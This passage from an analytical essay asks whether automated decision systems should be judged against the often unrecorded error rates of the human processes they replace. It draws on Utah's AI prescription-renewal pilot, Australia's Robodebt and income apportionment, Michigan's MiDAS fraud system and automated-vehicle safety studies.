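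These results are compatible with the earlier study. If 13% fewer treatment errors meant 13% fewer treatment failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need more than 40,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. This trial had about 4,700 in each and was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate. Reviewers of the notes saw treatment errors in about half of visits, while treatment failed within two weeks for about one patient in fifty, so either most of those errors do little harm or the harm takes longer to appear. The evidence so far supports the claim that the tool reduces errors as doctors judge them from notes, but doesn't show that patients come to less harm.

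### Utah: agreement as a measure of safety

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in JAMA Health Forum in March, gives access to care as the reason for the pilot, since doctors are scarce and appointments cost money. On its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises "the same safety and quality standards patients expect". Supporting that comparative safety claim requires an error rate for ordinary renewals.

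The published results of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah measure how often physicians agreed with the system. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, TechTarget reports. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Because they were checking the system's output, they knew what it had recommended, which probably made them more likely to agree. The state has since started an independent review.

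Suppose the reviewers are wrong in 5% of these cases. By the formula above, 91% agreement then means the system is wrong in 4% to 14% of them. It could be slightly safer than the physicians or nearly three times as error-prone.

Doctronic had relied on agreement with clinicians before. In a company study from July 2025, its system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a matching treatment plan in 99%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely. But if clinicians were wrongly prescribing antibiotics for colds, a system that did the same would be counted as agreeing with them.

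The Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) uses a different comparison. It considers whether the system should have access to patients' existing health records, and judges this partly by the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That is a sensible baseline, but it compares the information available to the system and to clinicians, not how often each is wrong. Independent doctors could estimate the clinicians' error rate by reassessing a sample of ordinary renewals.

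The pilot's first phase covers 250 patients, and a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to Healthesystems. Even if none of these patients came to serious harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at 1.2%. That limit would apply only to the AI with a physician checking it, and the pilot's goal is for the AI to renew prescriptions alone. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged Utah's medical licensing board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some of the state's licensing officials say the pilot blindsided them.

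### Deploying on an estimated baseline

Supporters of early deployment can argue that waiting harms patients. Even Newman-Toker and colleagues' lowest total is 549,000 serious harms a year, so a tool that prevented a small share of them would help many people. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, by which time newer software was available.

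The reply is that a large total of errors shows room for improvement but doesn't show that a particular tool delivers it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' performance on diagnostic cases. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance, although the model alone scored 92%. A tool can also reduce missed diagnoses by raising more false alarms, which Newman-Toker and colleagues say should not count as better diagnosis.

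Another argument for deployment is that some patients may otherwise get no care at all. Someone who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure pills, and even a fairly error-prone renewal system could be an improvement for that person. The argument is strong for such patients, but some of Doctronic's users could presumably have seen a doctor, and for them the system replaces a doctor's decision. The people running the pilot would have to find out how many users are in each group.

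The main argument against relying on estimates of human error is that a developer can pick whichever one its system beats. The estimates are 5%, 11%, 15% or 57%, depending on the setting and the definition. The baseline can also go out of date, particularly because clinicians may lose skill once they use AI. A regulator could limit the developer's choice by fixing the benchmark at the lowest defensible figure before anyone sees the system's results. Few claims about diagnosis would pass that test at present, because the estimates are so far apart.

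Penda's rollout suggests a way to avoid choosing between waiting for evidence and guessing. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, so it could start using the tool and measure the old process at the same time. It handles about 400,000 visits a year, so within months it could see the 80,000 or more patients that a trial needs to detect modest benefits. Following them up as thoroughly as Agweyu and colleagues did would be the hard part.

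## Welfare debts: errors the old process counted as correct

The correct amount of a welfare debt can usually be worked out, because a payslip shows what a person earned and a formula in the law turns those earnings into a benefit payment. Yet for decades Australian officials raised wrong debts without recording them as errors, because the official method was wrong.

The best-known case is Robodebt, run from 2015 to 2019 by the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices. The department's successor, Services Australia, lists four versions of the scheme. The second, an online system launched in July 2016, caused the public outcry.

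### How Robodebt produced a debt

The scheme compared two records. Recipients had told Centrelink what they earned each fortnight, and employers had told the tax office what they paid each person over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the calculation in roughly these steps:

1. Take the person's annual income from the tax office.
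2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare that average with the income the person declared for each fortnight.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to, treat the average as their real income and demand the difference in benefit.

In practice the system often spread the income over whatever period of employment the employer had reported, which could be shorter than a year.

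Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly declares no income and receives $500 each time. The system averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced the benefit to $50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

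Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If a man on the same benefit all year earned $200 every second fortnight and declared none of it, he received $50 too much in each of those 13 fortnights, a total of $650. His average income of $100 a fortnight is too low to reduce the benefit, so the system finds no debt.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a real case that resembles the first example. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit. According to the tax office's data, she had worked for her old employer for the whole financial year, so the system averaged her pay over all of it. She did not answer the first letter, and in late 2016 she received a debt notice for $5,874.53.

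Ms H sent in bank statements and her employment contract. An officer looked at the case and repeated the system's mistake, deciding that she had worked there all year. A debt collector then demanded immediate payment, and Centrelink told her that without payslips and a certificate from the employer there was nothing she could do. In January 2017 a manual reassessment reduced the debt to zero. The department had held the decisive evidence since December 2010, when Centrelink contacted the employer and confirmed that she had stopped work on 26 November.

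Ms H had to look for evidence because the scheme moved the burden of proof to the recipient. The department has legal powers to demand payroll records from employers, but under Robodebt it stopped using them for this purpose. Its letters asked about earnings from as far back as 2010, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. If someone did not reply, the system used the average. Moynihan points out in *Robodebt* that officials took this silence as confirmation that the algorithm was right.

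Averaging is least suitable for the people most likely to claim benefits. According to an expert report for the later public inquiry, summarised in Austaxpolicy, it assumes stable earnings through the year. Casual workers rarely have stable earnings, and neither do students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

### What compliance officers had done before

Under the old process, the department's data matching found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. A compliance officer contacted the recipient and, if the recipient seemed to have been overpaid, required payslips or similar proof. If the recipient did not provide it, the officer used the department's powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer.

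Officers could average annual income too, but only after trying every possible way to get the real figures. The department's guideline warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year, as happened to Ms H. The department told Glenn that it had averaged incomes in this way since the early 1980s.

The old process therefore contained the same kind of error. When an officer used averaging after exhausting the other options, the resulting debt counted as valid under the guideline, so nobody had a reason to log it as a mistake. It is not known how many of these debts were wrong.

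Robodebt turned this last resort into the usual method. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people subject to the online system. These figures come from the department's own data, reported in the findings of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces those findings at length.

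The department could have predicted this from its 2015 pilot. Only 40% of people contacted it after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures. So about 80% of cases would rest on those figures alone, 60% because the person didn't respond and 20% because they accepted them. The letter asked people to "confirm" their income, and many did so because the annual total was correct, without knowing that the system would spread it evenly over the year.

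### The Ombudsman's reassurance

By early 2017 journalists and campaigners were saying that the system had a 20% error rate, because about a fifth of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing. Glenn rejected that description in his April 2017 report. He thought it was reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy, and that a letter to someone who could explain it was not an error. He added that the 20% was consistent with the manual process, in which the share of people who owed nothing had risen from 17.23% in 2007–08 to 25.5% in 2009–10. He would have been concerned by a much higher figure under the new system.

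Glenn had a point that the letters asked questions and did not claim debts. But the 20% counts people whom the department cleared after they gave an explanation. It leaves out people who owed nothing but received a debt notice because they never replied. The manual process partly guarded against this, because an officer could ask the employer when the recipient did not reply.

In the invented figures below, both processes contact 1,000 people. The officers find everyone who owes nothing, while the automated system clears only those who reply. The reply rate is 40%, as in the pilot.

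| | Manual process | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| People who owe nothing | 200 | 500 |
| Of those, cleared | 200 | 200 |
| Share of all people contacted who were cleared | 20% | 20% |
| People given a false debt | 0 | 300 |

The reported figure is 20% for both processes, but one of them has given 300 people debts they do not owe. Real officers would miss some cases too, so the actual difference would be smaller.

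The example assumes that a larger share of the people contacted by the automated system owed nothing, which is likely. Officers had examined the riskiest 20,000 files a year. From July 2015 the department investigated the next 100,000 using a method similar to the one it later automated, and then moved all the remaining cases into the online system. Glenn acknowledged in a footnote that these remaining cases might include more discrepancies that were not debts. In the pilot, 30% of all cases ended without a debt, compared with 23% of those in the targeted risk categories. The share of people cleared stayed near 20%, which is a reason for suspicion because it should probably have risen if the new system was as good as the officers at clearing people.

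The older percentages were also a doubtful benchmark. They were already seven years old, and they come from a progress report on data matching under a 1990 law. According to another of Glenn's footnotes, Robodebt's predecessor did not operate under that law, so the percentages seem to describe a different programme.

The 20% figure also doesn't account for the size of a debt. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms D received a demand for $2,203.24, which staff reduced to $332.21 after looking at her payslips. She still owed something, so she was not counted among the people with no debt, although 85% of the original demand was false. Three other complainants had similar reductions, and the total demanded from the four fell from $10,945 to $1,717 after reassessment. People who complain are not a random sample, so these cases can't show how common such errors were.

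Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, but it had not. He concluded that the department could not say how often either error occurred or how large the errors were. He suggested testing a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not replied, which would have been a re-decision sample. His report also criticised the unclear letters, the poor help for recipients and the rushed rollout, and recommended a full evaluation before the system expanded.

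Even so, he described the debts as accurate on the information the department had at the time. By that standard, Ms H's debt was accurate until someone reopened her file. The table shows how the comparison changes with the definition of error.

| What counts as an error | Automated system | Manual process |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting someone who turns out to owe nothing | About 20% | 17% to 26%, apparently from another programme |
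| Raising a debt from averaged income | 76% of people in the system by January 2017 | Unknown, but officers averaged only as a last resort |
| Demanding more than the person's real fortnightly income justifies | Unknown | Unknown |

Glenn's reassurance is based on the first row. The third row matters most to the person who has to pay, but it has no figure in either column.

### From 20,000 reviews to 783,000

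Even if the two rates had been equal, the new process would have affected roughly 40 times as many people. The department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the manual process. If 20% of the people contacted owed nothing, that would be about 4,000 people a year under the old process and 157,000 under the new one. Each of them would have to find old payslips or risk a false debt.

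Examining more cases doesn't make a process less accurate per case. The old process also left some 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined, so it missed real overpayments. A supporter of Robodebt could argue that these were a different kind of error, made on a large scale. If missed overpayments count as errors, the automated system may have reduced them.

The department could not judge whether that outweighed the false debts, because it had counted neither. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 or so reviews in each of those years had already recovered most of the overpayments by value. It also said nobody knows how many of the later debts would have been worth the cost of recovering once payslips had been obtained.

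A missed overpayment costs the treasury a little, but a false debt of several thousand dollars can ruin a low-income household. Ms C, another of Glenn's complainants, received a demand for $4,386.09 and agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week. She wrote to a minister that she had lost a job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Staff later reduced her debt to $507.55.

### Corrections that nobody counted

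The department had early signs that debts were wrong, but it either read them as good news or dealt with them one at a time. It noted that appeals in the 2015 pilot were below the normal rate. About 2,600 people made 45 appeals, or roughly 2%, and nine people withdrew theirs. Appeals are a weak measure of error, especially here, because most recipients had never been in touch with the department. Officials had already treated this silence as acceptance of the debt, and they then treated it as a sign that the process worked.

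Reviewers had finished eight appeals, changing the debt in five and cancelling it in two. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate. But in two cases the department already held the information that altered the result, as it did in Ms H's case.

The complaint figures were similarly misleading. By the end of February 2017, the department had recorded complaints for less than 1% of the letters it had sent. Glenn suggested that staff had settled many disputes by reassessing the debt and had not logged them as complaints. A recipient could therefore prove a debt false and have it removed without being counted in the complaint figures.

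Some recipients went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. Several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Those rulings came from outside the department and applied a different standard, so they could have exposed the error in every averaged debt. But the department recalculated the individual debts, did not appeal, and kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few people could see the pattern.

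In 2019 Masterton, a welfare recipient, took her case to the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt. The department then chose to recalculate the debt from other evidence, hoping to reach zero and end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

### The claim that nothing had changed

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. In November the Federal Court made a declaration to similar effect in another recipient's case, Amato, and the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. The following year it announced that it would repay $746 million to about 381,000 people. It wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

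The government refunded debts based wholly or partly on averaging because the method was unlawful, without working out what each person had really earned. Every averaged debt was therefore a legal error, although some recipients had been overpaid when judged by their actual fortnightly income. The number of those recipients is unknown, so the refunds can't be used to count how many people had owed nothing.

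The Royal Commission, reporting in July 2023, called the government's defence that the system had not changed a "falsehood". The defence was partly true, since Glenn was satisfied that the data matching was the same, and officers had sometimes averaged incomes before. But the Commission identified five differences that affected the result. The department now treated tax data as the main evidence of income, without confirming it. It made recipients disprove the figure, and averaged automatically when they did not. It also did nearly everything online and reviewed several past years at once.

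Some officials recognised the change at the time. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a February 2017 email warning the department's head of "a very dramatic change" in how it assessed income and calculated debts.

The comparison with the old process was already misleading before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The March 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how income was assessed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal.

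In the same report, released in March 2026, the Commission found that Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. When his office asked about the 2014 legal advice, she approved a reply suggesting that the advice concerned a different proposal and that changes to the scheme had since resolved the legal problem. Wilson said she might not have read the reply closely. The Commission made both findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case.

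The deception doesn't fully explain why the Ombudsman's published report was so reassuring. The Commission found that an appendix to his office's draft, dated 10 March 2017, had analysed the averaging correctly, listed its faults and concluded that no statute authorised it. The version published in April omits that analysis, and the Commission calls the omission unexplained. It instead describes the system's rules as accurately capturing the requirements of law and policy, and for the next two years ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

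The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several changes that would make such errors easier to find. It said agencies should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and should document the assumptions behind plans for recovering debts. It also said the government should open the rules of automated systems to independent experts, and the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions.

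### Income apportionment: an older mistake

A Senate committee recommended a more direct remedy in the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*: the department should check debts manually and base them on actual fortnightly earnings. But officers who worked from payslips had been making a different mistake since long before Robodebt.

Benefit fortnights and pay fortnights often start on different days. When staff reviewed someone's benefits and could not tell exactly when the person had earned the money, or when the two periods did not line up, they spread the pay over the days it covered. Part of it could then count towards a benefit fortnight in which the person had not earned it. The law did not allow this practice, known as income apportionment, in these situations. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for the Australian Parliament, explains the practice and gives a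 worked example.

A casual worker receives unemployment benefit for two fortnights that overlap three of her pay periods. Based on the earnings she reported, she should receive $526.50 in total. Apportioning the same pay gives $463.80. A reviewer who used apportionment would therefore find an overpayment of $62.70, or 12% of what she had correctly received.

The simple benefit rule from the earlier example shows where such differences come from. Suppose a man earns $400 in one week, and his two-week pay period runs one week into a benefit fortnight in which he earns nothing. Apportionment assigns $200 of his pay to that fortnight and reduces his benefit by $50. If he was not yet on benefits in the week he worked, he has a false debt of $50. If he was on benefits throughout, his benefit should fall by $150 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second. Apportionment instead reduces it by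 $50 in each, which leaves him overpaid by $50.

The Department of Social Services estimates that apportionment could affect 5.3 million debts, belonging to 2.9 million people and worth $4.3 billion. The practice goes back to at least 1991, and officials have been unable to find out when or why it started. They learned of the problem in late 2020, and the public did in August 2023 through a statement from the Ombudsman.

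This changes the comparison between Robodebt and the manual process. The payslip method, which had seemed correct, was often unlawful too, so some debts that staff corrected after complaints may still be wrong. Ms D's $332.21 debt may be one of them, because staff calculated it from her payslips. If reviewers had re-decided a sample of cases in 2017, they would probably have missed this error because they would have used the same method. They would still have caught the much larger errors that averaging produced.

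A later sample gives a better idea of the damage. From November 2023, Services Australia re-examined 2,150 randomly chosen records. Of these, 1,117 concerned employment income and had led to a debt, a tribunal decision or a back payment. Staff had used apportionment in 714 of the 1,117, or 64%. The agency could recalculate 457 of those, including 410 ordinary debts. It lowered 264 of the 410 debts, raised 119 and left 12 unchanged. In the other 15 cases, it found that it owed the person money.

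Apportionment had made about 97% of the recalculated debts wrong by some amount, but the recalculations reduced their total value by only 7% because many of the errors cancelled out. Defenders and critics of the old process would therefore cite different figures. If the 7% held for the whole $4.3 billion, the net overcharge would have been about $300 million. That is a rough guess, because older debts were overrepresented in the sample and the recalculation covered only cases with enough surviving evidence.

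The recalculations are also an imperfect reference standard. Checkers examined 506 of them and found mistakes in 194 (38%), even though experienced staff had done the work after extra training. The checkers corrected the mistakes they found. But if specialists get this many calculations wrong at the first attempt, ordinary officers may well have made other mistakes in the past.

According to Klapdor, who also draws on an earlier sample, the agency could recalculate only a small proportion of affected cases. In the later sample it could recalculate 64%, but only 21 of those 457 recalculations relied entirely on the most exact evidence, which was what the person had earned each day. Most of the rest relied on the date of payment, which can be well after the date of the work.

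The main obstacle is missing evidence. Computer records do not show whether staff used apportionment, so somebody has to read each file. Many older files exist only on paper, and it took 12 weeks to retrieve a batch requested for 893 people. In 20 cases the archive had no records. Even where files survive, a full recalculation took between an hour and a half and four and a half hours on average, depending on the type of case. At the lower figure, 5.3 million debts would take about 8 million hours, or some 4,700 people working for a year.

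The correct way to count income for these debts was in dispute until recently. In 2024 the tribunal interpreted the income rules differently from the Department of Social Services, and in July 2025 the Federal Court sided with the department. Staff may now count income when a person received it, even if the person clearly earned it earlier. Under the tribunal's interpretation, the same files could have produced different debts.

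In August 2025 the government announced a resolution scheme instead of a general recalculation. People with affected debts from 2003 to 2020 could apply for a payment of up to $600, but earlier debts were excluded. New legislation would "provide legal clarity" about past apportionment, and the government also planned to raise the threshold below which it waives debts from $200 to $250. A capped payment avoids millions of hours of work, but most of the old debts will never have a corrected figure.

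### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with more serious consequences. In October 2013 it introduced software called MiDAS, which could automatically issue fraud accusations against claimants. The software took the wages employers had reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. A person who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits.

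The agency later reviewed its findings. In the first batch, it reversed 93% of those MiDAS had made automatically. At an interim count, it had reversed 47.5% of the findings involving staff. The final count, in 2017, covered findings up to August 2015. By then the agency had reversed 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of 22,589 with some human involvement.

The 44% comes from staff working within the new process, on cases that MiDAS had flagged and with the wage figures it supplied, so it can't be treated as the human error rate or used to conclude that the software was about twice as bad. Averaged wages caused most of the reversals in the staff's cases too. The staff may also have handled different kinds of cases from those the software decided alone, and "some human involvement" could mean very little.

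To measure the old process's error rate, reviewers would have to apply the same standard to fraud findings made before October 2013. If 10% of those findings were wrong, the automatic findings were wrong more than eight times as often, not twice as often. If the old staff also routinely averaged wages, the gap could be much smaller. The 44% cannot show which is closer to the truth.

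## Whether being safer than the old process is enough

Suppose reviewers had found that 90% of Michigan's fraud findings before October 2013 were wrong. MiDAS would then have been more accurate than the old process, since the agency reversed 85% of the system's automatic findings. Few people would think that a good reason to keep using MiDAS.

The usual argument for deploying an improvement has four premises and a conclusion:

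1. The old process causes a certain amount of harm.
2. The new system causes less.
3. The two kinds of harm are comparable.
4. The old process is the right alternative to compare with.
5. Therefore, the organisation should deploy the new system.

In the Michigan example, the new system does less harm than the old process. The argument fails because the agency had better alternatives than its old staff's methods. It could have checked people's weekly wages before accusing them, or stopped making accusations on this evidence.

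### Who has to prove the improvement

The harm old processes cause is hard to deny, because people who looked for unrecorded errors in the hospitals, clinics and debt files described above found them. But the argument also requires a rough idea of how many errors there were. If nobody has one, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the data and gains from approval. Fraade-Blanar, in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, argues that automated vehicles must prove themselves against the safety people already expect from cars. If missing records counted in the new system's favour, an agency could help its preferred software by keeping poor records of its staff's mistakes.

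Nobody had to show that the old process was safe. A regulator who presumes it is safe may keep a dangerous process in use simply because nobody recorded its errors.

The old process is often still running, so someone can measure it, and this dispute then matters less than it seems. The burden should fall on whoever can get the missing figure most cheaply, usually the organisation that does the work now. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies a similar principle from accident law to AI, that liability should rest with the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

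### Three rules for one case

Sometimes a regulator has to decide before anyone has measured the old process. Suppose the process has 100 recorded errors per 100,000 decisions. The best estimate is that 20% of its errors were recorded, so it made 500. But the recording rate could be as high as 50%, which would mean 200 errors, or as low as 10%, which would mean 1,000. Two companies offer replacements. Careful tests show that system X makes 300 errors per 100,000 decisions and system Y makes 450.

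The regulator could use the recorded errors as the limit, or the best estimate, or an absolute safety target, here 400 errors.

| | System X (300 errors) | System Y (450 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the records (limit 100) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Trust the best estimate (limit 500) | Deploy | Deploy |
| Absolute target (limit 400) | Deploy | Refuse |
| Effect of deploying if the old process made 200 errors | 100 more errors | 250 more |
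| Effect if it made 500 | 200 fewer | 50 fewer |
| Effect if it made 1,000 | 700 fewer | 550 fewer |

Trusting the records never makes things worse, provided the recorded errors are real, but it can leave many avoidable errors in place. If the best estimate is right, refusing system X means 200 avoidable errors in every 100,000 decisions. Trusting the records also relies on an estimate, since it assumes that every error was recorded.

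Acting on the best estimate gives the best result on average if the estimate is unbiased. But a small error in the estimate could overturn the case for system Y, which is an improvement only if the old process recorded less than 22% of its errors, and the estimate is 20%. System X is an improvement unless the old process recorded more than a third of its errors. A sensible regulator might approve X and allow Y only in a randomised trial that also measures the old process.

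The absolute target can be applied without knowing anything about the old process, but for the same reason it can't guarantee an improvement. If the old process made only 200 errors, system X meets the target but makes 100 more. If the old process made 1,000, the target rules out system Y and leaves a much worse process in place, because the target applies only to new systems.

Best estimates are also open to abuse. The number of errors they permit is 100 divided by the assumed recording rate, so halving that rate doubles the limit. A consultant who assumes a rate of 5% can present a system with 1,900 errors as an improvement. At 1%, the limit is 10,000 errors, or one decision in ten. No one can refute such a figure from the records, because the alleged errors aren't in them. An estimate should therefore count only if it comes from a sample of real cases and someone with no stake in the outcome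 fixed it before seeing the new system's results.

### The cost of waiting

Gathering more proof takes time, during which the old process keeps causing harm. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They modelled road deaths under 500 scenarios and found that in every one, introducing automated cars early saved more lives in the long run.

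RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and cover 80% of American mileage after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

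Most of the benefit in the early scenario comes from the assumed improvement after launch. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If every car had become 10% safer at once and stayed that way, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year, or 185,000 fewer over 50 years. So the argument depends on systems learning from use, which requires somebody to record their errors. Robodebt applied the same formula to hundreds of thousands of people without improving.

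Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars would improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo's record is some evidence against that view. The company achieved its large reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of 1% of what Americans drive in a year. That result covers one company on city streets, but it suggests that a small, closely watched fleet can become much safer than human drivers. Once it has, further delay in wider use would lead to many avoidable injuries.

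Kalra and Groves also build the disputed premise into their model by assuming that the cars are 10% safer than people. They acknowledge that there was no accepted way to tell when a real car had reached that level. Their work shows the harm of delaying a system known to be better, but it can't show whether a given system is better. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and says he had no influence on the report.

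Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who made a similar case in the New York Times. Doctors stop a medical trial early if the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and the neurosurgeon sees the same "public health imperative" to expand automated driving. But doctors can make that decision because they can see from a control group how patients fare without the treatment. The analogy therefore offers little support for fast deployment unless someone has measured the old process.

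### Whether the harms are comparable

The simplest defence of comparing harms is that a death is equally bad whether a drunk driver or a software fault caused it. Anyone who refuses to count the two kinds of death together may choose the process that kills more people. Still, comparing only the totals can leave out differences that matter.

Whether a safer process is good enough depends partly on who gets hurt. Suppose the old process seriously injures 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and the new one injures 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 40%, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the cars, face twice the risk.

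The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) considered the related question of whether a car's software may aim to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash. It thought this could be justifiable if the programming lowered the risk to every road user equally. Everyone would then have reason to agree to it before knowing who would be hurt, whereas the pedestrians in the example would have no such reason.

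Taken strictly, though, a rule that no group may be worse off could block a change that saves thousands of lives but slightly raises the risk to a few people. Almost any change harms some group if the groups are small enough. The rule is also hard to enforce for small groups because there is little data on them. The IIHS study, for example, had too few Waymo crashes with cyclists to tell whether the cars endanger them more or less than human drivers do.

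Unlike a person, software can also repeat one mistake everywhere. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major intersections. Waymo also issued a recall that month because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives both examples and quotes the engineer Phil Koopman, who thinks companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after a major software update.

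Shared errors can make a track record nearly worthless. In a hypothetical office that decides 100,000 cases a year, staff get 1% wrong, independently of each other, so they make about 1,000 errors a year. The software that might replace them makes no errors unless a bad update makes every decision that year wrong, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. It also averages 1,000 errors a year in the long run, but there is a 90% chance that it will make none in its first ten years. After those million correct decisions, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate at three per million, when the true long-run rate is 10,000 per million, because the rule assumes that cases are independent.

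However, shared errors are easier to fix. One update can correct every car in a fleet, while human drivers have to be corrected individually. But somebody has to notice the error and act on it. In Robodebt, the department kept averaging incomes for years after tribunal members had spotted the error.

Finally, people may lose the chance to get an explanation or a remedy. If an old process makes 100 wrong decisions and corrects 60 of them on appeal, 40 remain. A new system that makes 70 and corrects 20 leaves 50, so it makes fewer errors but does more lasting harm. An organisation can account for this loss of remedy by counting the errors that remain after appeal, as long as it also checks cases that nobody appealed.

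Blame is harder to count. Htin describes the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin proposes that courts presume negligence when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised process for managing risks. That would make compensation easier to get, but the victim might still never learn what went wrong.

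### Whether the old process is the right alternative

The best reason to compare the new system with the old process is that the old process will usually continue if a regulator refuses the new system. A better alternative doesn't save anyone if nobody will adopt it. But "the old process" can mean several things, and sometimes other options are available.

Automated cars are often compared with either the average driver or a careful one. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating total crashes if the cars replace a typical mix of drivers, but it can be the wrong one for an individual. Someone who has half the average crash rate and switches to a car that is 10% safer than average increases their own risk by 80%. If careful drivers switched first, a car that is safer than the average driver could even increase total crashes.

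Repairing the human process may be another option. Robodebt's planners could have asked what the existing compliance officers would achieve with more staff or better access to employers' payroll records. A fair comparison would be between the new system and the best use of the same money on the old process. It should include only repairs that someone is prepared to pay for, because an opponent could always imagine a better one.

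Zipper also compares automated cars with other ways of preventing crashes, such as roundabouts, protected bike lanes and devices that stop cars from speeding. He argues that many of these are cheaper and have already proved effective. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues for public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. Zipper also points out that if automated cars were 20% safer per mile but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

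These are good reasons not to give automated cars priority in public spending, but weaker reasons to ban them, because, as Zipper accepts, a city can build bike lanes and license robotaxis at the same time. The extra driving is a stronger objection to licensing because the cars may cause it.

An unlawful old process can't serve as the standard. New software that halved the errors from income apportionment would have been an improvement, but if it still apportioned pay where the law did not allow it, every debt it changed in this way would still have been unlawful. Debt collectors can also stop, as the Australian government eventually did with averaged debts. Hospitals can't stop diagnosing patients while they look for a better method, so the comparison with existing practice matters more there.

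### What British and German rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires more than an improvement on the average driver. The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim seems broad enough to cover crashes caused by extra traffic.

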